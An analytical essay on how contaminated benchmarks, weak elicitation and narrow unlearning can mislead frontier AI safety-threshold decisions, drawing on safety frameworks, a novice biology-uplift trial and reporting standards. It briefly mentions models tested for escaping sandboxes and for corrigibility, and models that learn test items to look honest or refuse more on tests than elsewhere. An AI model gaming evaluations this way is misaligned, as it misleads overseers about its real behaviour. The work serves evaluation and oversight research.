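OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a release can depend on much more than a capability score. OpenAI delays models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. OpenAI has also begun to require safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular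 use.

The reviews consider the model and its safeguards together. OpenAI wants evidence that the model behaves as intended and that monitoring can catch it when it doesn't. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its isolated test environments. Capability benchmarks don't measure any of this, so two models with the same score could receive different decisions if one tends to exceed its instructions or is harder to monitor.

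xAI still used benchmarks and similar tests in its assessment in April 2026. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes tests of the model's capabilities in weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, which xAI ran under its December 2025 framework. That framework set no limit on capability in any of these areas. xAI tested for manipulation before adding it to its main risk categories in the June framework.

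In July, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed the industry's frameworks in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. These gaps make one another worse, because if a company sets no quantitative threshold, outsiders have to trust its judgement, and without an independent audit or a named decision-maker they can't tell how it reached that judgement or who is responsible for it.

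## Which way does contamination push a threshold decision?

Contamination can bring safeguards in too early or too late, depending on the rule that turns a score into a decision. It raises the score on a capability test, so the model looks more dangerous than it is. But if the developer compares a new model with an older one that had seen the test, the older model's inflated score makes the new one look safer than it is. A model that has learned the items in an honesty or refusal test looks better behaved than it is.

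A small formula shows the direction of the error. Let *a* be the score without contamination and *e* the chance that exposure turns a failure into a success. The measured score is then

*s* = *a* + *e*(1 − *a*).

This is the formula from the bicycle quiz, except that *e* is now the share of answers that leaked and that the model remembers. If half the answers leaked and the model remembers half of those, *e* is 25%. The formula and the numbers in the table are illustrations, not findings about real models.

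| Rule | Without contamination | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score must stay below 30% | 20% | 40% | Safeguards come too early |
| New model must score no higher than an older one | New 45%, old 30% | New 45%, old 47.5% | A more capable model passes |
| Model must be dishonest in under 50% of cases | 60% | 48% | A dishonest model passes |
| Score with safeguards on must stay below 30% | 38% | 28% | A capable model passes |

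Esposito and Zhang describe a score more generally, as true quality plus systematic bias plus random noise. The inflation *e*(1 − *a*) is part of the bias, so repeating the test won't average it out. Song and colleagues define confidence in a score by the absolute gap between the contaminated and uncontaminated results. That is a sensible measure of trust, but it drops the sign of the gap, which a threshold decision depends on.

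The formula assumes that leaked items are no easier than the rest. Esposito and Zhang expect easy items to leak more often, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies of them circulate. The model would have answered many of the easy items correctly anyway, so the true inflation would be smaller than the formula's estimate.

### A ceiling on capability

Suppose a model would score 20% on a clean hacking test and *e* is 25%. Contamination raises its score to 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 40%. A developer with a ceiling of 30% will order more tests or add safeguards, although the model's clean score is 10 points below the ceiling. This cautious error takes time and money, and users may lose some legitimate help, but it doesn't lead the developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards.

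The developer can work backwards from a measured score if it knows *e*:

*a* = (*s* − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

Usually it knows only a range. If *e* could be anything from 0 to 25%, some scores still settle the question and others don't.

| Measured score | Possible score without contamination | Above the 30% ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 4% to 28% | No |
| 40% | 20% to 40% | Impossible to tell |
| 50% | 33% to 50% | Yes |

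A score between 30% and 47.5% doesn't settle whether the model is really over the ceiling. At 40%, the model is over it if *e* is below about 14% and under it if *e* is higher. Better information about *e* would narrow this range. If the developer could show that *e* was at most 10%, only scores between 30% and 37% would remain unclear.

Developers seldom publish that information. Angulo and colleagues had outside coders examine 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. Of these documents, 5% fully described a control against leaked test items, and another 16% mentioned one without the necessary detail. The coders looked at only the first capability score in each document, so they may have missed better descriptions of later tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also found that most developers neither track nor disclose contamination.

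### Explaining a warning away

A developer that sees a score of 40% can attribute it to memorisation and release the model as planned. The explanation may be true, and outsiders who don't know *e* can't refute it. But if the model had not seen the test, its real ability is 40%, and the developer has dismissed a correct warning.

False alarms make this more likely. If five models in a row exceed the ceiling because of leaked answers, and closer testing finds nothing dangerous each time, staff will learn to expect that result. When a sixth model reaches 40% through real ability, its score will look the same as the others. This argument rests on clear incentives rather than recorded cases: a release is valuable, and contamination is a respectable reason not to delay it.

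The explanation should have to meet a numerical standard. If a model scored 40% and the ceiling is 30%, the developer has to show that *e* exceeds 14% to bring the model under the ceiling, and evidence that some answers leaked doesn't show that. A developer that discounts a hacking score because the benchmark is public should also apply a similar discount to the coding scores in its advertising, or explain why those benchmarks leaked less.

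Subtracting the inflation can also make a score less accurate. Suppose a model's full ability is 40%, but the evaluator's prompts and tools bring out only 20%. With *e* at 25%, leaked answers raise the result to 40%, which happens to be correct because the two errors cancel. A developer that removes the inflation but ignores the poor elicitation gets 20%, half the model's full ability, and concludes that the model is well under the ceiling.

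Poor elicitation is common enough for this to matter. In the audit by Angulo and colleagues, only 13% of the documents fully described the effort put into eliciting the model's ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets a biology threshold at an error rate of 41.3%, the average for human experts on BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA, so a model with a lower rate does better than the experts. Leading models were already close to the threshold with little elicitation, and the report warns that they might fall below it with more. Contamination would have lowered their error rates and weak elicitation would have raised them, so the published rates alone don't show on which side of the threshold the models belonged.

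### A comparison with an older model

METR's example safety framework lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model it already considers safe. The developer must find no materially new way for the model to cause harm and know of no other change that would raise the risk. The new model must also not outscore the reference by more than a negligible margin on quick capability benchmarks. A model that qualifies gets lighter testing and may get less outside evaluation. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, qualifying under the European Union's code can also free the developer from publishing summaries of its framework and model report.

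Suppose the reference model's real ability is 30% and *e* is 25%. It scores 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 47.5%. A new model that was not trained on the test scores 45% and meets the benchmark condition, although it can solve 1.5 times as many tasks as the reference model. If the leak had affected only the new model, it would have looked too dangerous and received a full assessment. The direction of the error therefore depends on which model was trained on the test.

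A developer could create the dangerous combination by improving its practice, for example by starting to filter benchmark items out of its training data between two releases. The older model would keep its inflated score, while the newer one would get a lower, uninflated score. METR's condition about other changes should catch this, but only if the developer knows that the older model saw the test. METR also requires the developer to have good visibility into the reference model, for example through access to its weights and training details. A developer with that access could search the training data for the test.

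Equal contamination in both models causes a milder problem. It keeps the scores in the right order but multiplies the difference between them by 1 − *e*. If the real scores are 30% and 50% and *e* is 25% for each, the measured scores are 47.5% and 62.5%. The measured rise is 15 points instead of 20, so a rule that requires full testing after a 20-point rise would not trigger it.

Angulo and colleagues argue that contamination disrupts the ranking of models, partly because how much it inflates scores depends on a model's size. Xiao and Cheng found only small changes in rank. But a comparison with a safe reference involves only two models, so if their scores are close, swapping their order would change the decision.

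In another comparison, the European *Code of Practice* (2025) exempts a developer from the commitment to secure a model against theft if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that thieves gain little by stealing a model weaker than one they can already download. But because one such model is enough, a single inflated score could affect the decision. If 19 downloadable models score 30% on a benchmark and a twentieth scores 47.5% because it memorized the test, a developer whose model scores 45% could point to the twentieth. The exemption concerns capabilities in general, so one benchmark shouldn't be enough to claim it.

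A developer can also compare a new model with one that it considers dangerous. Under METR's example framework, a model is presumed to have reached the tier for chemical and biological weapons if it performs about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers of those models had added safeguards as a precaution because the models might have reached similar thresholds. If contamination inflated those models' scores, an equally capable model that hadn't seen the tests would score too low for the presumption to apply. The framework allows better evidence, such as a laboratory study with novices, to override the presumption.

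Even a fixed ceiling depends on a comparison if the developer derives it from another model's score, as METR's template for developers behind the frontier recommends. Suppose a developer subtracts a safety margin of 10 points from the contaminated reference model's score of 47.5%, which gives a ceiling of 37.5%. An uncontaminated model that scores 35% would pass even though it is more capable than the reference model. To err on the side of safety, the margin has to exceed the inflation in the reference score. Expert scores are a better starting point if the experts had not seen the questions.

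### Tests of honesty and refusal

On these tests a good score means good behaviour, so contamination makes a model look safer. Suppose a model that is dishonest in 60% of cases under pressure learns the honest answers to a fifth of the items in an honesty test. It is still dishonest on 60% of the other four-fifths, so its overall dishonesty rate falls to 0.60 × 0.80 = 48%. That is below a 50% limit like the one xAI attached to MASK. In the formula, *a* is the 40% of cases without dishonesty and *e* is 20%, so *s* rises to 52%.

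A leak this size is enough because the model was fairly close to the limit. It would have to learn just over a sixth of the test items to get under the limit, whereas a model that was dishonest in 72% of cases would have to learn about 31%. Either model would remain as dishonest as before in conversations that don't resemble the test.

The same calculation applies to refusals. xAI's limit allows a model to answer up to 5% of the restricted queries in an internal test set. A model that would answer 6% fails, but if it has learned to recognize and refuse a fifth of the test's queries, it answers 4.8% and passes. An internal test won't leak through the web, but a developer can contaminate it by using its queries, or close copies of them, in refusal training. If that training also makes the model refuse new harmful requests more often, the improvement is real.

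xAI's earlier draft also proposed limits on a model's preferences. It gave example limits for how strongly a model's preferences could correlate with gaining power, and an example minimum for corrigibility, the willingness to let people change the model's values. A model that had learned which answers the testers wanted could meet these limits without having the preferences they describe.

Some proposals combine capability triggers with safety benchmarks, such as the "dual-trigger" framework recommended in a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). Contamination makes a model look both more capable and better behaved, so the capability result becomes more worrying and the safety result less so. A leak in the safety benchmark can then cancel a correct warning about capability if the developer acts only when both results are bad, but not if one bad result is enough.

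### A ceiling measured with safeguards on

The ceilings in xAI's draft may have applied to a model with its safeguards on. xAI listed safeguards including refusal training, filters and "circuit breakers", which interrupt the internal activity that leads to hazardous output.

Exposure can make such safeguards work better on the test than elsewhere. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers on a hazardous-knowledge test with a ceiling of 30%, and its safeguards block questions whether or not it knows the answers. If they block 5% of new questions, the model would score 38% on those, above the ceiling. But if its developer has tuned the safeguards on questions like those in the test, they might block 30% of the test questions. The model would then score 28% and pass.

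Remembered answers, by contrast, raise the score. If exposure also turns a quarter of the failures into successes, the model can answer 55% of the test questions correctly, and the safeguards would have to block about 46% of those correct answers to bring the score below the ceiling. The two effects can partly cancel, so a score measured with safeguards on doesn't show whether the error is upward or downward.

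How often a model refuses also depends on the form of the question. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, tested four 2024 models on the chemistry part of WMDP. The models almost never refused its roughly 400 multiple-choice questions. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended ones and kept the 39 that a safety filter marked as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of those, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with only 10% to 15%.

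The multiple-choice scores of those models therefore mostly measured knowledge, even with safeguards on, so a ceiling on the scores would have been a poor test of the safeguards. A developer could later train a model to refuse multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry. Its score would fall, but the model might still help people who want a chemical weapon, because they don't usually ask multiple-choice questions.

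Bowen and colleagues recommend testing a model both with and without its safeguards. As an example, they treat 60% on the chemistry questions as unacceptably high. GPT-4o and o1 scored between 70% and 75%. Contamination alone could explain why they exceeded 60% only if *e* were at least 25% for a score of 70%, or nearly 38% for 75%. A moderate leak would therefore not change the capability result. The refusal result is less certain because it is based on 39 questions.

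### Removing only the knowledge a test covers

Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it loses some knowledge and keeps the rest. It can be a real safeguard, but if a developer uses a benchmark to decide what to remove, the model's score on that benchmark will fall further than the danger does.

Suppose a hazardous field consists of 10,000 facts, of which a model knows 8,000, and a four-choice test covers 400 of them. The developer removes exactly those 400 from the model. Its score drops to about 25%, the level of guessing, but it still knows about 7,680 facts, 96% of what it knew before. Although nothing has leaked into the model, the test no longer measures its knowledge of the field, for much the same reason as in ordinary contamination. The developer has fitted the model to the test items instead of to the capability they represent.

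Li and colleagues published WMDP together with an unlearning method called RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activity when the model processes hazardous text. On WMDP's biology questions, RMU lowered the score of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, from about 64% to 31%, while Zephyr's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only about a point. RMU did not train on the questions themselves, but its biology training text came from papers that the question writers had used, so WMDP was a favourable test of how much knowledge RMU had removed.

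Later experiments found that much of the knowledge was still there. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, fine-tuned them on some of those facts, and tested them on others that couldn't be inferred from the first group. Accuracy recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning on just ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous ability that RMU had suppressed.

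Unlearning can be too shallow, as these results show, or too narrow, as in the example of the 400 facts. Either problem makes a low score after unlearning weaker evidence than the same score from a model that never learned the material. Refusal training can also leave knowledge in place. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models to comply with requests, refusals fell sharply but accuracy on the multiple-choice chemistry questions stayed the same, so the models already had the knowledge before fine-tuning.

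METR's example framework recommends filtering hazardous chemical and biological material out of the training data. Such a filter is a safeguard if it covers the whole subject. Removing copies of the test questions is also good practice, because it keeps the test uncontaminated. A filter that removes only the papers behind the test questions lowers the score but leaves the rest of the subject in the training data, so it is not a safeguard and does not keep the test uncontaminated.

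### Does inflation err on the safe side?

Someone might argue that contamination is harmless for safety because it only overstates danger. METR's template doesn't discuss contamination, but its limits are deliberately low, which also errs on the side of caution.

The argument is right when a model scores below a fixed ceiling. If leaked answers can only raise a score, the model would score no higher without them. A model that scores 28% on a badly leaked test would score at most 28% on a clean one, so a developer with a 30% ceiling doesn't need to know *e*. An old public benchmark can therefore still show, with little effort, that a weak model is below the ceiling. This holds only if the evaluators elicited the model's full ability with its safeguards off, nobody removed the tested knowledge, and the ceiling doesn't come from another model's inflated score.

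Elicitation is the condition most likely to fail. Bowen and colleagues advise treating capability results as lower limits, because a better prompt or tool might always bring out more. Someone who worries only about contamination would treat the same results as upper limits. A score affected by both incomplete elicitation and contamination is neither limit, so the developer has to decide which error is larger before adding a safety margin.

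The argument also holds only if an early alarm does no harm. If *e* is 25%, a ceiling of 30% catches every model whose real score is above about 7%. That trigger is too sensitive to separate models that need urgent attention from those that don't. A developer with few specialist testers will either spend their time on the wrong models or raise the ceiling until the alarms stop. If it raises the ceiling to 47.5% to allow for contamination, a clean model can score 45% without triggering an alarm.

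The argument that inflated scores lead to cautious decisions fails outright for comparisons and for tests of honesty or refusal, where inflation can make a dangerous model look acceptable. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend stating what decision a score will inform before treating a difference in scores as a difference in capability. This is essential when scores may be contaminated, because the same inflated score can lead to a cautious decision under one rule and a reckless one under another.

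The same contaminated score can lead to extra testing at first and later let a more capable model pass. Suppose a model with a real ability of 30% scores 47.5% and exceeds a ceiling of 40%. The developer tests it more closely, finds the risk acceptable and releases it. So far, contamination has only caused extra work. A year later, the developer uses that model as its safe reference, and a new model with a real ability of 45% passes the benchmark comparison because it scores below 47.5%.

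## What must support a public score before a threshold rests on it?

A model can score high without having seen leaked answers and still be of little use to an attacker. A developer therefore needs further evidence before treating the score as a sign of what a person could do with the model.

### What a clean score leaves open

In 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed how eight developers tested for biological risk. It found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. VCT, LAB-Bench and WMDP were the most common benchmarks, and models had largely saturated the last two. Epoch AI considered VCT the most informative because it covers practical knowledge that someone working with animal viruses would need. Epoch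 AI had doubts about ProtocolQA, partly because a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

Epoch AI concluded that a low score on these benchmarks is a good sign but a high score is ambiguous. People who doubt that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons argue that an attacker needs manual skills learned by doing and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. The tests barely cover either obstacle. Epoch AI still largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to add safeguards, because the tests could not rule out the danger.

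### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models help novices in a laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a common laboratory virus for carrying genes into cells. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

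The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

One of the models, OpenAI's o3, scored 44% on VCT, according to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The average expert virologist scored 22.1%, about half as much. A model can therefore outscore experts on questions about laboratory problems without enabling most novices to complete the laboratory work.

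But the trial doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that it could reliably detect only a very large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

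Other results favored the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. In an analysis devised after seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit both modest help and no help, though modest help is more plausible.

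The records suggest some reasons for the gap between test scores and results. In the DNA task, models often recommended wrong sequences or materials, and Hong and colleagues suspect that novices lacked the knowledge to notice. Benchmark questions, by contrast, come from experts who know what to ask. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

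The trial is weak evidence about how much the models of 2026 could help. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last two weeks or so, later models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and people have had more practice using models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants had only eight weeks, though they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. For newer models, the trial mainly shows that an expert-level score is not enough to establish that novices would succeed, and it leaves open whether they would.

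### Weak elicitation and low scores

Weak elicitation can make a low score misleading. An appendix to the European Union's code of practice therefore requires developers that sign the code to use elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and matches what potential attackers could do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises this standard.

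In the trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although most models can interpret a photograph of a failed experiment. An evaluator who elicits a model expertly may therefore measure more capability than a novice would get from it. Expert elicitation is still right for a threshold about skilled attackers, and it is a sensible precaution for one about novices, because a skilled person could package good prompts and tools for others.

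The answer format can hide an improvement too. Reed and colleagues report that o1 and o3 both scored 59% when OpenAI tested them on an early version of VCT in which the model picks one option. When VCT's makers used the harder format, which requires every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A developer that relied on the first result would have concluded that o3 was no better than its predecessor at troubleshooting virology experiments.

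Elicitation can also inflate a score. If an evaluator tries 30 prompts on a set of questions and reports the best result on the same questions, part of that result is luck. In its *Best Practice* guidance (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends using a handful of items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

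Reserving 20% to 30% of a 40-task test like Cybench for the final score would leave 8 to 12 tasks. For a model that solves half of them, the margin of error would be about 28 to 35 percentage points. It is better to tune the prompts on a small public benchmark and report the score on a separate held-out test.

### Testing in stages

A developer could deal with these problems by testing in stages, starting with the cheapest test. A model that clearly falls below the trigger at one stage needs no further testing for that risk, and every other model goes on to the next stage.

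| Stage | Evidence | What clears the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Public benchmark with a deliberately low trigger | A score clearly below the trigger | Clears few leading models |
| Held-out test | Fresh private tasks | A score clearly below the level of concern | Measures the model's answers, not what people achieve with them |
| Human test | Expert red-teaming, or a trial with novices | Help clearly below a limit set in advance | Slow, expensive and often too small |

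Official guidance already contains parts of this rule. The International Network describes automated tests as particularly useful for screening, alongside periodic human review. The example framework in METR (2025) includes safety margins and sets points during development for lighter and fuller evaluations.

**The screen.** The developer first estimates *c*, the lowest score that a model with the dangerous capability would be likely to get. A model passes the screen if

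*s* + 1.64 × SE + *h* < *c*,

where *s* is its score, SE is the standard error and *h* is an allowance for weak elicitation. The factor 1.64 gives a one-sided 95% limit, because only an underestimate matters here. There is no allowance for contamination, since leaked answers would only raise a capability score.

Suppose *c* is 50%, *h* is 10 points and a model scores 35%. On a 400-question test, the left side comes to 48.9%, so the model passes. On a 40-question test, it comes to 57.4%, so the model goes to the next stage despite having the same score. The value of *h* is partly a guess, which the developer can improve by fine-tuning a similar model for the task and measuring how far its score rises.

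This screen would save little work for the leading developers. Their models had passed expert level on most public biology benchmarks by 2025, so those models would nearly always go on to the second stage. The screen is more useful to a developer whose model is well behind the leaders, or one that releases many small models.

Private tasks remove the main route by which answers leak into training data, and several groups now write them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI released in October 2026 with the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI). Scale keeps the data private so that models can't have seen it. Accuracy was generally about 50% across roughly 30 leading models, and the best reached about 67%.

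An accuracy score of 67% is hard to use in a threshold unless people with known skills have answered the same questions. It would be a warning if novices scored 20% and experts 60%, but not if second-year students scored 80%. FedScoop also reports that models usually answered questions even after identifying them as having both harmful and legitimate uses. That finding concerns safeguards, so a developer should keep it separate from the accuracy score when judging capability.

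In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge the quality of that help. This is faster than a randomised trial, but it doesn't measure what a novice would achieve, as a trial does. The result also depends on who the specialists are and how long they work, and Epoch AI notes that developers often don't disclose who did the red-teaming.

A developer must not clear a model just because a trial finds no significant difference, since a trial that is too small will usually find none. It should decide in advance how much help would be acceptable, and clear the model only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below that limit. If the limit were a doubling of the success rate, the trial by Hong and colleagues would not have been enough to clear the models of 2025, because its interval extends to 2.62.

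Reliable evidence on rare successes requires many participants. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, by the same formula as for the fresh-public gap. Measuring how far people get, as well as whether they finish, would give more information from a smaller group. US guidance on such studies is still at an early stage. CAISSI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for comments on a draft in November 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's new term for AI.

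Combining the stages also adds risk, because any one stage that wrongly clears a dangerous model lets it through. If each of the three stages independently clears 5% of dangerous models, about 14% get through. Cutting the error rate at each of the first two stages to 1% would reduce the total to about 7%. The early triggers therefore have to be low enough to send many harmless models on for further testing.

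### When a public score is enough

A public score may rule a capability out if the test covers a skill that the harm requires and the model scores below the low trigger with its safeguards off. The score doesn't support that conclusion if weak elicitation or unlearning explains it, or if the model stayed below the trigger only because the trigger was based on another model's inflated score.

A high public score alone should seldom be enough to conclude that a model has a dangerous capability. Leaked answers may have raised the score, and even an uncontaminated score doesn't account for the manual skill and equipment that an attack needs. The gap between the test and the harm can be smaller in computer security, because breaking into a realistic system is close to the harm itself. A high score in that field would be persuasive if the model repeated it on new systems.

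A developer can still act on a high score before it knows what the score means, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. The safeguards then stay until the developer produces enough evidence to show that the model doesn't need them.

### Who may discount a high score

A developer that attributes a high score to contamination has a conflict of interest. Epoch AI points out that developers have an incentive to underreport dangerous capabilities or test for them too little. The developer may propose discounting the score, but three conditions should hold before the discount changes a decision.

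First, the developer must have written its rule for discounting a score for contamination before seeing the score. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which scores would indicate that a capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those ranges before running the test. In their example, an evaluator registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting, while a score above 60% is only minor evidence for it and leads to more testing. A contamination rule could take the same form and specify which fresh test would resolve doubts about the score.

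The developer also needs to measure the gap between the model's scores on public and fresh items. Suppose a model scores 60% on a public benchmark and 35% on fresh items of the same difficulty. The developer can put the fresh score into the screen's formula, with the same *c* of 50% and *h* of 10 points, instead of estimating the inflation and subtracting it. The model passes with 400 fresh items but not with 40, in which case the high public score stands until someone writes more items.

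Finally, someone outside the company should check that the new items are comparable and that the elicitation was equally good on both sets. Otherwise, a developer could produce a gap between the scores by writing harder questions or using worse prompts. The reviewer needs the transcripts and the results on each item, and the developer should appoint the reviewer before either score is known. During the drafting of the European code, industry representatives opposed compulsory outside assessment. The European think tank interface replied that profit and conflicts of interest make purely internal checks unreliable, and cited the scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing.

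### A form for each published score

Angulo and colleagues propose a short disclosure form to accompany every published score. It has four fields:

- **Strata:** the score on each named group of items, such as easy and hard ones, with the number of items in the group.
- **Elicitation budget:** the software used to run the model and its version, the computing budget, the number of attempts, and how the evaluator combined them.
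- **Contamination controls:** a separate entry for each of the five routes by which answers can leak, marked as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable.
- **Regeneration:** whether the makers have published a procedure for generating new items.

An entry of "unknown" should come with a reason, because the remedy depends on whether nobody could know, nobody checked, or the developer knows but won't say. An evaluator who never read the transcripts can still read them, but only the developer can settle what was in the training data.

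A worked example for a clinical-genomics test shows how the form limits what evaluators can claim. The evaluators could mark leaks of test items as controlled because they kept the answers private. They marked leaks of source documents as not controlled because the questions came from public case reports. They had cut off the network and read the transcripts, but nobody had monitored the isolation from outside, so the form's rules required them to enter "unknown" for answers acquired during the test.

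The audit that found full details of elicitation in only 13% of documents also found that no document addressed all five routes. Two outside coders started with 41 documents, and 38 remained after exclusions. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, disclosed the least, which Angulo and colleagues attribute to the number of tests each card has to cover.

The coders often disagreed. The study measured their agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which in its basic form is

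κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. For the eight items the coders rated, κ ranged from 0.00 to 0.35. When one coder rated some documents a second time, the two sets of ratings agreed at 0.84.

Some of the low κ values are less bad than they look. If two coders each mark "absent" on 90% of documents at random, they will agree 82% of the time, so 82% agreement gives a κ of 0. This explains the low κ for leaks of source documents, which almost no document discussed, but not the one for answers acquired during a test, where the coders often disagreed about whether the question applied at all. On elicitation budgets, the coders gave the same rating only 48% of the time, and one of the researchers settled the disputes. The 13% is therefore approximate, though the finding that few documents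 report elicitation fully is probably sound.

An evaluator filling in the form would have an easier task than the coders, because it would know what it had done. But outsiders cannot verify the entries, and Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that the form may encourage people to write "controlled" without evidence. For a threshold decision, a reviewer should see the evidence behind every "controlled" entry.

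### STREAM, the European code and US guidance

Three documents now set expectations for tests of this kind. They differ in what they ask of a developer.

| | Status | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Voluntary reporting standard | 28 items of information on each chemical or biological benchmark and its interpretation | Whether the test was any good |
| European code | Voluntary to sign, with legal benefits | Sound, realistic and repeatable tests, with strong elicitation | Which score should trigger safeguards |
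| US draft on benchmark testing | Voluntary guidance | Good practice in choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks | Other kinds of test |

STREAM covers only how a test is reported, so a developer could satisfy it with a poor test as long as readers had enough information to see that it was poor. If some details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues let the developer show them to an independent body, which then confirms them in the published report. STREAM's checklist has no item on contamination. The form by Angulo and colleagues fills that gap, and they designed it to be used with STREAM.

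Reed and colleagues compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard. None gave full details of elicitation or specified what result would have changed its conclusion. All three reports predate the standard, so the comparison provides a baseline and doesn't measure compliance.

Epoch AI gives an example of a threshold made unclear by poor reporting. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 set a level of concern at five times the score of people using only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, which is impossible unless the scale goes above 100%. The report didn't explain the scale.

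The European code goes further than STREAM because it covers the quality of the test. According to the International Network, the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity, which contamination undermines, means that the result reflects what the test is supposed to measure. External validity, which the trial with novices called into question, means that the result holds outside the test. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume signatories comply with the EU's AI Act, which is a strong reason to sign.

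The US draft, NIST AI 800-2, came out in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents its practices as preliminary and voluntary, and acknowledges that benchmarks can't meet every purpose of an evaluation. The International Network's guidance, which builds on the draft, tells evaluators to consider the risk of contamination when they choose a benchmark, and recommends private questions or answers to reduce it. NIST has also begun testing models on data that developers haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that this programme will start with models that interpret images, so it doesn't yet supply held-out tests of dangerous capabilities.

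A developer that meets all three sets of expectations may still have to decide for itself which score triggers safeguards and when to discount a high score because of contamination. Those decisions belong in its safety framework.

### Cost, delay and trust

Human trials are expensive. The 153 participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues attended 37 four-hour sessions on average, about 22,600 hours in total, and staff, materials and the laboratory add to the cost. A small developer couldn't pay for that, and a large one couldn't do it for every release. The staged rule limits the cost because it doesn't require trials for weak models. Epoch AI suggests running such studies at regular intervals, for example every six months. Several developers could also share the cost of a trial. A trial result should carry over to a newer model only if that model does no better on the held-out test, so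 rapid progress would still require frequent, expensive trials.

Delay is harder to avoid. The trial ended in August 2025, but its results appeared in February 2026, when newer models had replaced those it tested. If a developer had to wait that long before each release, it would probably look for ways around the rule. It is more practical to release the model with safeguards and use the trial to decide whether to relax them, although some legitimate users will lose help in the meantime. If anyone can download the model's weights, however, the developer can't add safeguards or withdraw the model later, so the evidence has to come before release.

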